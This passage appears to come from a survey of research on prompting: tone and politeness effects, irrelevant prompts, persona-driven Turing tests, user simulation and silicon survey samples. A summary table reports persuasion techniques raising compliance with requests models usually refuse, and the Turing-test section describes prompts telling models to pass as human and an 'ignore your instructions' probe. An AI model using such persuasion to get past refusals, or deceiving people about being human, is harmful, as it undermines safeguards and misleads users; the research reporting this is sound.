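In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the test with the same model, and the gap almost disappeared. GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prompts and 82.6% with very rude ones. Neutral prompts, which had scored in the middle the first time, now scored lowest at 80.4%.

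In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the same kinds of phrases with 1,446 questions on three other models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Very rude prompts did worse in 27 of 36 comparisons with neutral or very polite ones, usually by less than two points. Only four of the 54 comparisons between tones were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. All four were in philosophy or law, and the largest difference was 3.2 points. The effects mostly faded when the researchers pooled results across subjects.

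Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found much the same in a simpler comparison, reported in *Prompting Science Report 1*. They began GPQA Diamond questions with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question", and asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each question 100 times. On average, the wording made almost no difference, except that "please" helped GPT-4o mini on one of three measures of success. But on one question GPT-4o's accuracy was 61 percentage points higher with one wording, and on another it was 63 points higher with the other wording.

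With 100 tries per prompt, ordinary randomness can't easily explain differences that large. A more likely cause is that the researchers had set the models to choose the most probable next token each time. This makes answers more consistent, but when two answers are almost equally probable, a trivial change in wording can switch which one the model usually gives. Such switches help on some questions and hurt on others, so they largely cancel out over a whole test.

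Telling the models how to present their answers mattered more than being polite to them. Without that instruction, the share of questions they got right all 100 times fell by 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12 for GPT-4o mini.

### When the prompts have the same length

The 2026 study by Dobariya and Kumar also included 570 questions from MMLU and two more extreme tones, flattery and threats. Some models now seemed very sensitive to tone. GPT-5-nano scored 82.4% with neutral prompts and 71.2% with threats. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 73.0% with polite prompts and 60.5% with flattery. However, the flattering phrases could run to three sentences, while the neutral prompts had no added phrase.

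Two months later, Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, gave the same four models 570 questions from the same test. They added 18 to 25 words of text for every tone and told the models to reason step by step. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the best and worst tones.

| Model | Different lengths | Similar lengths, step-by-step answers |
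|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.5 | 3.0 |

The two largest effects shrank to three points or less. The researchers changed the length, the wording and the style of answer together, so it isn't clear which change was responsible. But if threats really made the model perform worse, a shorter threat should probably still have done so.

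Tone had a greater effect on how much the models wrote. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's answers averaged 1,222 tokens after the neutral prompt and 2,195 after the polite one, an increase of 80%, which raises the cost for anyone who pays by the token. The increase is also relevant to the idea that kindness or pressure makes a model try harder, because writing out more reasoning is one of the few ways a model can put more work into a question. The longer answers were no more accurate, with 87.7% correct after the polite prompt and 88.3% after the neutral one.

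Part of the difference comes from what the prompts asked for. The rude prompt told the models to answer immediately and without extra text, which probably explains why GPT-4o's answers were shortest under that prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got 25 questions wrong with the rude prompt that it got right with the neutral one. In about 20 of them, it chose a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut. A polite request to hurry might have had the same effect.

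Tone may matter more for qualities that an exam doesn't measure. Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, rated 22,500 replies to prompts in three languages on qualities such as clarity, depth and conciseness. The effect of politeness varied with the language and the model, so this study doesn't support a general rule either.

### Prompts that have nothing to do with the task

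Measuring how much irrelevant text affects a model's accuracy helps in judging whether politeness or fear caused a change. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write instructions about topics such as style, ritual or persona, with no reference to the test questions. A filter rejected any that contained words related to the subject or to methods of solving problems. The researchers tested 24 prompts on training questions, had the model rewrite the best five into 24 new ones, and repeated this for three rounds of rewriting in total. They then measured accuracy with the winning prompt on questions not used in the search.

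Qwen3.5-27B, the largest of four models, averaged 73.2% over seven tests with the irrelevant prompts, compared with 60.1% with the best of seven standard prompting methods and 68.0% with a method that optimizes prompts for each test. OLMo-3-7B also did better than with the best standard method, by about eight points, but the two smallest models gained nothing. Prompts made mostly of meaningless strings also helped Qwen3.5-27B. On a set of GPQA questions, it scored 55.2% with these prompts, 54.4% with readable irrelevant prompts and 41.1% with the best standard method.

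The search kept the best of up to 96 candidates, so these gains don't measure the effect of a random irrelevant sentence. If unrelated wording typically moved a model's accuracy by two points in either direction, the best of 96 prompts would beat the average one by about five. The main results also include no test without an added prompt, so the irrelevant prompts may look better partly because the standard methods lowered accuracy. The gibberish prompts kept a few English words specifying the answer format, which may have helped the grading program recognize the answers.

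The winning prompts also transferred poorly from one set of questions to another. OLMo-3-7B solved 89.7% of a set of school math problems with the prompt found for them, but only 14.2% with a prompt found for medical questions.

Irrelevant text could even make a model get questions wrong that it normally answered correctly. Qwen3.5-27B usually got about 96% of the questions right in an easy science test. The researchers searched for prompts that would make it fail, and with those prompts it gave wrong answers 81% of the time. The prompts played on themes of misdirection, but they contained no argument and no pressure to agree with anyone.

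The effects of tone in the length-matched study were only 0.8 to 3 points, small enough that irrelevant wording could plausibly produce them. A better comparison would use many unrelated sentences, all as long as the polite and rude ones and none selected for its results. If the effect of "please" fell within the normal range for those sentences, it would need no psychological explanation. The same control would be useful in the persuasion studies, where prompts without any persuasive cue already differed by 38 points.

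Even so, it makes sense that the results are stronger for willingness than for accuracy. A model that refuses to call someone a jerk is able to write the word, so a cue only has to make that reply more likely. If the model lacks a fact it needs for a hard chemistry question, a threat can't supply it. Expert personas showed a similar split, with a safety persona increasing refusals while accuracy stayed the same or fell.

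| Technique | Outcome measured | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven persuasion principles, 2025 | Compliance with requests the model usually refuses | GPT-4o mini | About 33% → 72% |
| Seven persuasion principles, 2026 | Compliance with requests about regulated substances | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash | 35.3% → 51.3% |
| Commitment alone, 2026 | Compliance with requests about regulated substances | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash | 47% → 83%, possibly by continuing a pattern |
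| Payments, threats and emotional appeals | Accuracy on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash | No reliable average gain; almost +10 points for one prompt in one model |
| "Please" or "I order you" | Accuracy on GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Almost no average difference; over 60 points either way on single questions in GPT-4o |
| Very rude instead of very polite wording | Accuracy on 50 questions | GPT-4o | +4.0 points in 2025, +0.4 in 2026 |
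| Very rude instead of neutral or very polite wording | Accuracy on 1,446 questions | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout | Usually slightly lower, by 3.2 points at most |
| Seven tones of similar length | Accuracy on 570 questions | GPT-4o, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.8 to 3.0 points between best and worst |
| Irrelevant prompts chosen by search | Average accuracy on seven tests | Qwen3.5-27B, OLMo-3-7B and two smaller models | +13 and +8 points over the best standard method in the two larger models; no gain in the others |

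## Passing as a human in conversation and acting like one in a task

A persona prompt rarely makes a model more accurate, but some users only want the model to resemble a person. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test for this, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to seem human. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which.

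### A 19-year-old who never uses periods

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this three-party version with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. The interrogator chatted with both witnesses side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. They analyzed 1,023 games.

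All the language models received a prompt that gave the rules of the game and some recent news, and told them to convince the interrogator they were human. In some games, the prompt also described a persona, a nerdy and introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, doesn't know much about the world and doesn't try very hard to seem human. With this persona, the model was told to keep most messages under five words, use some slang, and leave out apostrophes and periods at the end of sentences. The software delayed each message to imitate the time a person takes to read and type.

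The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine over the real person. ELIZA is a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
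| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona added 37 points for GPT-4.5 and 18 for Llama. Without it, both models clearly failed with the students. Their results with the Prolific group were not significantly below 50%, but GPT-4.5 played only 76 of those games, so its true rate could plausibly be from 31% to 53%.

A persona prompt can evidently give a model a convincing manner. A perfect imitation of an ordinary participant would win only half its games, because the interrogator would have to guess. GPT-4.5 won 73%, so it must have matched the interrogators' idea of a human better than the actual humans did. Some interrogators who judged ELIZA to be human said an AI wouldn't be so rude or sarcastic. If interrogators were looking for whoever seemed least like a chatbot, a model playing a teenager who types "ngl" would have an advantage over a real student who writes in full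 sentences.

Jones and Bergen accept that style mattered but doubt that it explains the whole result, since the model had to seem more human than a real person in every game it won. That argument would be stronger if the interrogators had tested more than style. They mostly made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. The median game had eight messages, and a character who replies in under five words reveals little. Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few tried this.

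The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the persona's identity from that of the typing instructions. The rule about periods might have worked without the line "You're a 19 year old", which might have had little effect on its own. Testing a prompt with only the typing rules would show how much of the gain came from imitating a type of person.

### Writing the user's next message

A stricter test is to compare the model's words with what a real person wrote next. Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real or Robotic?* using WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. They gave nine open models the user's first message and the chatbot's answer from each of 2,000 English conversations. Using 46 different prompts, they asked the models to write the user's next message or indicate that the user would not reply.

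The researchers compared the real and simulated messages on 21 measures. One is whether the user replied at all, and the other 20 cover wording, grammar, meaning and style. For message length, for example, they checked whether the model wrote longer messages for people who really wrote longer ones. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Because nobody can predict a stranger's next message exactly, twelve of the researchers also attempted the task themselves for comparison. The table gives some of the results.

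| Measure | Nine models | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalization | 0.06 to 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Distance between grammatically linked words | 0.05 to 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Breadth of sentence structure | 0.03 to 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Message length | 0.08 to 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Punctuation | 0.05 to 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Formality | −0.02 to 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Readability | 0.16 to 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Type of request | 0.26 to 0.30 | 0.19 |

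All the models' correlations are low, but so are most of the annotators'. Averaged by category, the models were reliably worse than people only on grammar. The annotators' correlations come from just 293 messages, so each is uncertain by about 0.11 in either direction. Some of the smaller gaps may therefore be due to chance, but the gap in capitalization is too large for that. Someone who writes a first message in lower case will probably write the next one the same way. The annotators seem to have picked up on this, but the models mostly didn't.

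The models also rarely stopped when the real user did. In 62% of the conversations, the real user never replied to the chatbot's answer, but the models wrote another message 87% to 99% of the time. Their F1 scores for predicting endings ranged from 0.02 to 0.21, compared with 0.60 for the annotators and 0.55 for a coin toss. F1 combines the share of predicted endings that were real with the share of real endings that were predicted. It is a crude measure here, since a program that always stopped would score 0.77. More tellingly, the models stopped about equally often whether or not the real user had, while the annotators stopped more often when the user had.

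Better prompts helped with wording and grammar. On wording, the weakest model with the best prompt had an average correlation of 0.21, compared with 0.04 for the best model with the worst prompt. On grammar, the figures were 0.12 and 0.04. However, the worst prompt was very bad. It asked the model to be both an actor in an intricate play and a character from a novel set in the 1800s, and it labeled the chatbot's answer as the model's own. The best prompt told the model to pretend to be a human using ChatGPT, keep the style of the first message, be brief and not thank the chatbot. Telling models in general terms to write like a human didn't help. The score for endings was only 0.02 even with the best prompt.

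The models predicted the eleventh message of a conversation no better than the third, even though they had seen more of the user's writing by then. They did best with users who wrote like chatbots, politely and with few typing errors. This suggests that the models have one fairly fixed style that happens to suit some people, which is not what we would expect from the simulator view.

### Why good assistants make poor users

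Developers train the Assistant to be thorough, clear and cooperative, but users often leave out details, type as little as they can and change their minds halfway through. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue that this difference is why assistants imitate users poorly, and report that better assistants make worse simulated users.

Researchers built UserLM-8b to write the user's side of a conversation instead of the chatbot's. They started from a Llama base model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on about 344,000 WildChat conversations to predict the user's messages. For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the user wanted, without the details, so that researchers could later steer the simulated user towards a task. The model also learned to produce a special signal when the user would end the conversation.

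They used perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token, to measure how well each model predicted real users' messages. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. On a separate collection of conversations, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4 when given the summary, compared with 36.3 for the ordinary Llama assistant of the same size. A Llama assistant with 1 billion parameters did better than the larger one, at 20.8. This fits the claim about better assistants, although the two Llama assistants come from different releases.

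UserLM-8b's first messages also varied more than those GPT-4o wrote when playing a user. On a measure of how rarely messages repeat one another's words, UserLM-8b scored 94.6%, real users 94.0% and GPT-4o 74.4%. GPT-4o's prompt told it to reveal its request gradually, avoid being wordy and make an occasional typo.

Poor imitation matters when developers test chatbots with simulated users. GPT-4o completed 74.6% of a set of coding and math tasks when another assistant model played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. UserLM-8b's close match to real users' wording is a better reason to trust the lower figure than the drop itself, since a simulated user who wrote nonsense would also lower the score.

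Kang (2026), in the Berkeley doctoral dissertation *User Simulation via Language Models*, argues for going back to base models to simulate users. Kang attributes many reported failures to instructing an assistant to play a user, not to a limit of language models in general. In tests on several collections of conversations, base models were better than their post-trained versions at predicting what people said, and they preserved more of the variety in how people talk. Kang also proposes a compromise in which a base model writes several candidate messages and an assistant model picks one.

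Other results are less favorable to base models. When Ivey and colleagues repeated their test with three base models, these were somewhat better at ending conversations but no better at matching people's messages. The 70-billion-parameter Llama base model's average correlation on wording was 0.02, compared with 0.16 for the post-trained version. In the UserLM study, the 8-billion-parameter base model, before further training, also predicted users slightly worse than the assistant did, with a perplexity of 40.9. But UserLM models trained from base models ended up with lower perplexity than those trained from assistants.

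These results may be compatible. Base models have had little training in following instructions, and the prompts in *Real or Robotic?* were mostly instructions. They may be able to imitate many kinds of users, but only with further training or a prompt that reads like a natural document. Running the same base models on the same conversations with both kinds of prompt would test this.

### Choosing what to learn

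A language model can sound like a student more easily than it can behave like one. Its training data contains a vast number of messages by young people, but probably far fewer click-by-click records of what they do in psychology experiments. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared models with 175 people in an experiment of this kind.

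The participants played an alchemy game with six potions. On each turn, they chose a potion to brew, picked either two or four ingredients in order, and then saw whether they had found the right recipe. Each potion's recipe stayed the same throughout. With four ingredients, there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible recipes for a two-ingredient potion and 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 for a four-ingredient one. After a short practice, participants had 144 turns in which they could brew whatever they liked. They were then tested on every potion. They hadn't been told about the test or offered anything for learning the recipes, so they chose for themselves what to learn.

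People typically worked out one recipe after another, then cycled through the potions to practice them. GPT-5 tended to find one recipe and brew the same potion until the end. In its median run, it succeeded on every free turn but got only one in six (17%) of the familiar potions right in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely found any recipe and always favored the first potion on the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose potions much more like people did, but it learned all six recipes almost perfectly every time.

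The researchers then told some of the models "You are a university student participating in a psychology study to earn course credit". They also told these models that they didn't know what the study was about, and asked them to do their best and respond naturally. The table shows average results for people and for two models with and without this persona.

| Behavior | People | GPT-5 | GPT-5 as a student | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini as a student |
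|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recipe on free turns | 40% | 87% | 88% | 70% | 77% |
| Correct recipe for familiar potions in the test | 64% | 22% | 23% | 99% | 98% |
| Chose the same potion twice running | 54% | 93% | 95% | 53% | 33% |
| Complete cycles through the potions | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 10.3 |

The persona had almost no effect on GPT-5. It changed Gemini's behavior, but mostly made it less like people's. Without the prompt, Gemini repeated potions about as often as people did. With the student persona, it repeated them five times as often as real students. It may have been imitating an idealized student who revises diligently.

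The format may explain part of the difference, since people had to remember what they had tried, while the models could reread a written record of every turn. But shortening that record didn't make the models' choices more like people's. GPT-5.4, which played the original game through a web browser, also differed from people on nearly every measure. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their scores on the free turns further above the human average.

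The study also included Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from many psychology experiments to predict human behavior. Its results show that training a model to act like people in some tasks doesn't guarantee that it will do so in others. If such training carried over reliably, Centaur should have done best. It chose easy potions about as often as people did, but it switched potions too often, found the right recipe on only 26% of free turns and got only 17% of the familiar potions right in the test.

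Molinaro and colleagues also tried the models on a second game, in which players fill fishing nets and people tend to stick with one kind of catch for too long. Gemini and a Qwen model persisted about as much as people, though the human data was public and Gemini may have trained on it. Claude hardly ever switched, and Centaur switched too early. The researchers didn't try the student persona in this game.

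The difference in prompts may explain the contrast with the Turing test. The teenager prompt described the desired behavior, down to the punctuation, whereas the student prompt named a role and left the model to work out how such a person would play. A fuller prompt could mention that students get bored, forget recipes and try things in order. If that made the models' choices more human, it would show that they can follow a description of how people behave, but the researcher would have supplied that knowledge.

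### Characters who are too clever or too kind

Gemini's near-perfect test scores are a recent case of the old problem that models playing people can be too accurate. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*, had models play the participants in four classic experiments. The newer models of the time reproduced the main human findings in three of them, which involved dividing a sum of money, reading confusing sentences, and obeying orders to give electric shocks, as in Stanley Milgram's study. In the fourth, participants estimate quantities they are unlikely to know. Real people's guesses vary widely, but some models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, simulated people who were unnaturally accurate, which the paper calls "hyper-accuracy distortion".

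The successful replications are weaker evidence than they look, because training text contains many accounts of famous experiments. A model could reproduce Milgram's result by recalling it. The unnatural accuracy can't have come from recalling people's results, because people were much less accurate.

Models can hide what they know when the persona clearly calls for it, as the toddler prompts showed. But the persona "university student" doesn't specify which facts the person lacks, and post-training has given the model a strong tendency to answer correctly. The prompt for the teenager in the Turing test explicitly instructed the model not to show much knowledge of the world. Interrogators who judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something were among the most accurate, so a model that answers too well can reveal that it isn't human.

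The Assistant's good character may be as hard to suppress as its knowledge. *Too Good to Be Bad* (2025) had chat models play fictional characters at four moral levels, from paragons to villains. The portrayals became less faithful as the characters became less moral. Models had most trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often replaced scheming with open aggression. A model's general ability as a chatbot did not reliably predict how well it played villains, and models with strong safety training did particularly badly.

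Post-training is a plausible reason that models turn schemers into bullies, but schemers may also be harder to write than heroes because they have to say one thing while wanting another. Testing base models and their post-trained versions on the same characters would separate the two explanations. If the base models also turned schemers into bullies, post-training would not be the main reason.

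## Simulated survey samples

A model that simulates individuals poorly could still be useful if its errors cancelled out over a thousand people. Surveys have become slower and more expensive as fewer people agree to answer them, so some social scientists have given the questionnaires to language models instead. The result is a silicon sample, the set of answers a model gives when prompted with a different persona for each simulated respondent.

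### How GPT-3 voted

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced the method with GPT-3. One of their tests used the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters:

1. Take one real respondent and note facts such as race, gender, age, state, party and interest in politics.
2. Turn them into a short first-person profile, for example "I am 45 years old. I am white. I am a strong Republican."
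3. End the profile with an unfinished sentence, such as "In 2016, I voted for", and record the probability of each candidate's name as the continuation.
4. Repeat this for every respondent.
5. Compare the simulated votes with the real ones.

Nobody instructed GPT-3 to play a role. It was a base model, and it continued a text that a voter might have written. The profiles have to come from a real survey because a model's training text doesn't contain voters in the right proportions. A candidate's share of the vote is

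P(vote) = Σ P(profile) × P(vote | profile).

A representative survey supplies the first factor, so the model only has to get the second one right.

GPT-3's simulated electorate came close to the real one. It gave Mitt Romney 39.1% of the two-party vote in 2012, compared with 40.4% among the real respondents. It gave Donald Trump 43.2% in 2016, compared with 47.7%, and 47.2% in 2020, compared with 41.2%. The 2020 election was held after GPT-3's training text ended. The correlation between simulated and real votes was at least 0.90 in all three years. Argyle and colleagues concluded that the model had learned the outlooks of many different groups, and suggested testing questions and hypotheses on silicon samples before paying for human respondents.

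The test was fairly easy, though, because the profiles included each person's party, and a strong Republican's vote can be guessed without a language model. GPT-3 did worst with independents who leaned towards neither party, since that label is little help in predicting a vote.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

Simulation has done comparatively well at a task that needs only averages. In a survey experiment, researchers show a message to a random half of the respondents, and the message's effect is the difference between the two halves' average answers. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in such experiments. They released the results in 2024, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

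*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.85 between the effects GPT-4 simulated and the real ones. The correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies, which the model can't have read about, and GPT-4 predicted the effects at least as accurately as human forecasters did. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an adjusted correlation of 0.91 across 70 preregistered experiments.

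Experimental effects are easier to predict than opinions because some errors cancel. If simulated respondents in both the treatment and control groups are ten points too favorable to a policy, the difference between the groups is still correct.

If a simulation exaggerates every reaction, the errors don't cancel out, and a correlation can't reveal them. Suppose three messages really change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a simulation predicts 6, 12 and 18. The correlation is 1, although every prediction is six times too large. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) found a similar pattern when it simulated an experiment in which people read a news-style message about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus, then gave their views on federal spending. The effects on Qwen3.8-27B's personas had a correlation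 of 0.85 with the real effects. But a message changed the personas' views on its own topic by 0.64 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 in people.

The 2024 results were also much weaker for field experiments, and for differences in effect between groups such as men and women. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes a broader objection in its title, which Bang and colleagues' experiment illustrates. Even when they adjusted the simulated answers to match those of real people who had seen no message, the simulated effect of the messages was still several times the real one.

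### The right average with too little spread

Simulated people can match real people on average but vary too little. In 2023, political scientists gave ChatGPT personas based on 7,530 ANES respondents and had it rate, from 0 to 100, how warmly each felt towards groups such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants. Every simulated average was within one standard deviation of the real one, but the individual ratings were too close together. For example, the difference between partisans' warmth towards their own party and towards the other had a standard deviation of 31.4 points among real partisans and 16.1 among simulated ones.

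This variance collapse matters even if the simulated data is used only to plan a survey, because the number of respondents a study needs is proportional to (standard deviation / effect)². The researchers calculated how many partisans a study would need to detect, with 99% power, that this difference in warmth had grown since 2012. They got 33 using the simulated data and about 300 using the real data, which had a wider spread and a smaller effect.

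Almost half the associations between people's characteristics and their feelings in the simulated data also differed significantly from the real ones, and about a third of those pointed in the opposite direction. When the researchers repeated one of their prompts three months later, after OpenAI had updated the model, they got noticeably different answers.

Some loss of spread is a consequence of guessing well. The variance of people's answers has two parts:

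total variance = variance between profiles + variance within profiles.

A model that gives every profile its average answer misses the differences among people who share a profile. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) built personas from 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey and used 15 attitude questions for comparison. The profile explained 19% of the variance in people's answers. Even if a model predicted each profile's average perfectly, the standard deviation of its answers would therefore be only √0.19 ≈ 0.44 times the real one.

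Statistical models have the same problem, as Ku and colleagues showed with a telephone survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 elections. They gave three open language models each respondent's demographic profile and answers to 28 questions, and had the models predict the person's answers to 14 others. A random forest, a standard statistical method, predicted the same 14 answers after training on about 960 of the respondents. The last column compares the standard deviation of the predictions with that of people's answers.

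| Method | Correct answers | Spread relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% | – |
| Regression on demographics only | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Random forest | 58.3% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |

The best language model came within about six points of the random forest without training on any of the respondents, and two of the three language models kept more of the spread than the forest did. Variance collapse is therefore not a defect unique to language models.

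The accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because giving everyone the most common answer scores 46.6%. Qwen improved on that by 5.5 points and the random forest by 11.7, so Qwen's gain was a little under half the random forest's. The prompt also told the language models how the whole population had answered each question. This probably improved both the accuracy and the spread of their answers, but a researcher asking a new question wouldn't have this information.

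The spread also varied widely between questions. On whether a strong leader should be able to ignore parliament and elections, the standard deviation of the language models' answers was only 32% to 46% of the real figure, and the random forest's was 20%. On independence from China or unification with it, two of the language models gave answers that varied too much. Safety training doesn't consistently explain the lost variation. Removing the models' tendency to refuse requests raised the average spread slightly in gpt-oss but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.45 in Gemma.

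### Why a simulated Republican follows the party line

A silicon sample can nearly match the total spread of a human sample and still misrepresent the people it simulates. The table breaks down the variance that Suchecki and Florès measured, with the total for people set to 1. The models' values in the last two rows are approximate and calculated from the researchers' reported shares.

| Variance of answers | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
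|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the profile | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Not explained by the profile | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

Gemini exaggerated the differences between kinds of people and removed most of the differences among people of the same kind. These errors largely offset each other, so its total variation was only 11% too low. Its answers to the 15 questions also varied in only about five independent ways, compared with nearly ten for people's answers.

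In politics, the exaggerated differences are mostly between parties. Bang and colleagues gave three models personas based on respondents to three US surveys. The simulated answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's answers, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance.

A profile leaves out many of the reasons for a real Republican's opinions, such as a brother in the army or a flooded basement. That person may also never have thought about the party's position on a given issue. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse argued that most citizens' opinions on different issues are only loosely connected, and that consistent sets of opinions are found mainly among the politically engaged. The model has only the profile, and party is often the most informative detail in it, so the model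 answers each question roughly as a typical Republican would. Because it relies on party every time, all its answers lean the same way.

When a model exaggerates the gap between parties on each question, it exaggerates the correlation between answers to different questions even more. Suppose two parties are equally large, and 70% of one and 30% of the other support each of two policies. If party is the only thing connecting the two opinions, their correlation is (0.7 − 0.3)² = 0.16. If the simulated parties split 90% to 10% instead, the gap doubles and the correlation quadruples to (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64.

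GPT-6.1-Sol came close to this pattern on one survey, where its party gap was 2.2 times the real one and its correlation was 4.6 times the real one. However, it answered the whole questionnaire in a single reply, which may have made its answers more consistent.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found similar stereotyping in two Claude and two Llama models, on US attitudes and on values in 63 countries. In the US data, people's political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks. In the simulated answers, it explained up to about 67%. The larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest. Chen and colleagues also used the simulated answers to choose which group a company or campaign should target. The simulated gaps between groups were two to four times too large, and the resulting choice was wrong in 50% to 72% of cases,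 while a random choice between two groups would be wrong in about 50%.

An identity label in a prompt can also lead a model to portray a group as outsiders see it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested four models in studies with 3,200 people and 16 demographic identities. They argue that people rarely state their identity in what they write online, so a model learns to associate a group's name largely with what others write about it. If so, asking a model to answer as a member of a group has much less advantage than expected over asking it what a member would say. They also argue that training favors the most likely answer, which reduces the differences within a group, and that identity prompts treat identity as the essential fact about a person.

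A model that follows its personas more closely may exaggerate even more. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer a personality questionnaire as 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes. Some models ranked the personas on each trait almost exactly as the profiles described. In all of those models, personas described as high and low on a trait scored more than six standard deviations apart. Two bell-shaped distributions that far apart would overlap by only about 0.3%. The models also ignored parts of the profile. No model mentioned a persona's social class in more than 43% of self-introductions.

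### When more detail in the profile helps

Personas are most useful for questions on which people disagree. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on two US and two German surveys, using ten questions from each survey on which respondents were very divided and ten on which they nearly agreed. Without personas, the models came closer to the real distribution on the questions where people agreed, since a model's default answer tends to be the majority's. With personas, they did better on the divided questions.

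Most of the personas had five attributes chosen for the question. Choosing the five that correlated most strongly with the answer in the survey data worked better than letting the language model choose. But this requires human answers to the same question or a similar one, which makes it less useful as a substitute for a survey.

Adding a single fact to a persona prompt sometimes makes a large difference. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2026 study of the European Social Survey in which including the person's country raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52.

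Adding detail to personas doesn't necessarily make them more individual. A longer profile gives the model better clues to choose from, but the model still relies on only a few. In Suchecki and Florès's study, statements about personal values accounted for over half of what the profile explained in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with about a third in people's. When the researchers removed the most influential attribute, the second most influential took its place in 13 of the 15 questions.

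### Adding variety without adding noise

Researchers have tried to make simulated respondents follow their party's line less closely by making the model's choice of words more random (raising the "temperature"), telling it that real people hold mixed views, or giving each persona a life story. All three can lower the correlations between opinions on different issues, but Bang and colleagues show that they do so largely by making each simulated person inconsistent.

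Random noise in answers weakens every correlation. If half the variance in each answer is noise, a true correlation of 0.4 appears as 0.2. Someone who compares only the correlations may therefore conclude that the simulation has improved, when the personas are answering more erratically.

Bang and colleagues compared the simulated answers with those of people who took the same survey twice, ten days apart. On average, people's answers crossed the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases. The answers of Qwen's personas did so in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases under the usual remedies. Polling these personas on two dates would therefore show changes of opinion even if nothing had happened to cause them.

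Their own method, Latent-Predisposition Personas, gives each persona lasting reasons to differ from others in its party:

1. Randomly assign the persona a level of interest in politics, the importance it attaches to six values, and its departures from the party's position on each issue. Less interested personas depart more often.
2. Let the model answer, and record the probability of each option.
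3. Increase the probability of the likeliest options, so that the persona gives much the same answer each time.
4. Adjust the answers so that the totals within each party match those of a real sample.

The table shows results for Qwen on the survey used to develop the method. The correlation error measures how far the correlations between answers are from those in the real data, so lower is better. All the simulated samples received the adjustment in step 4.

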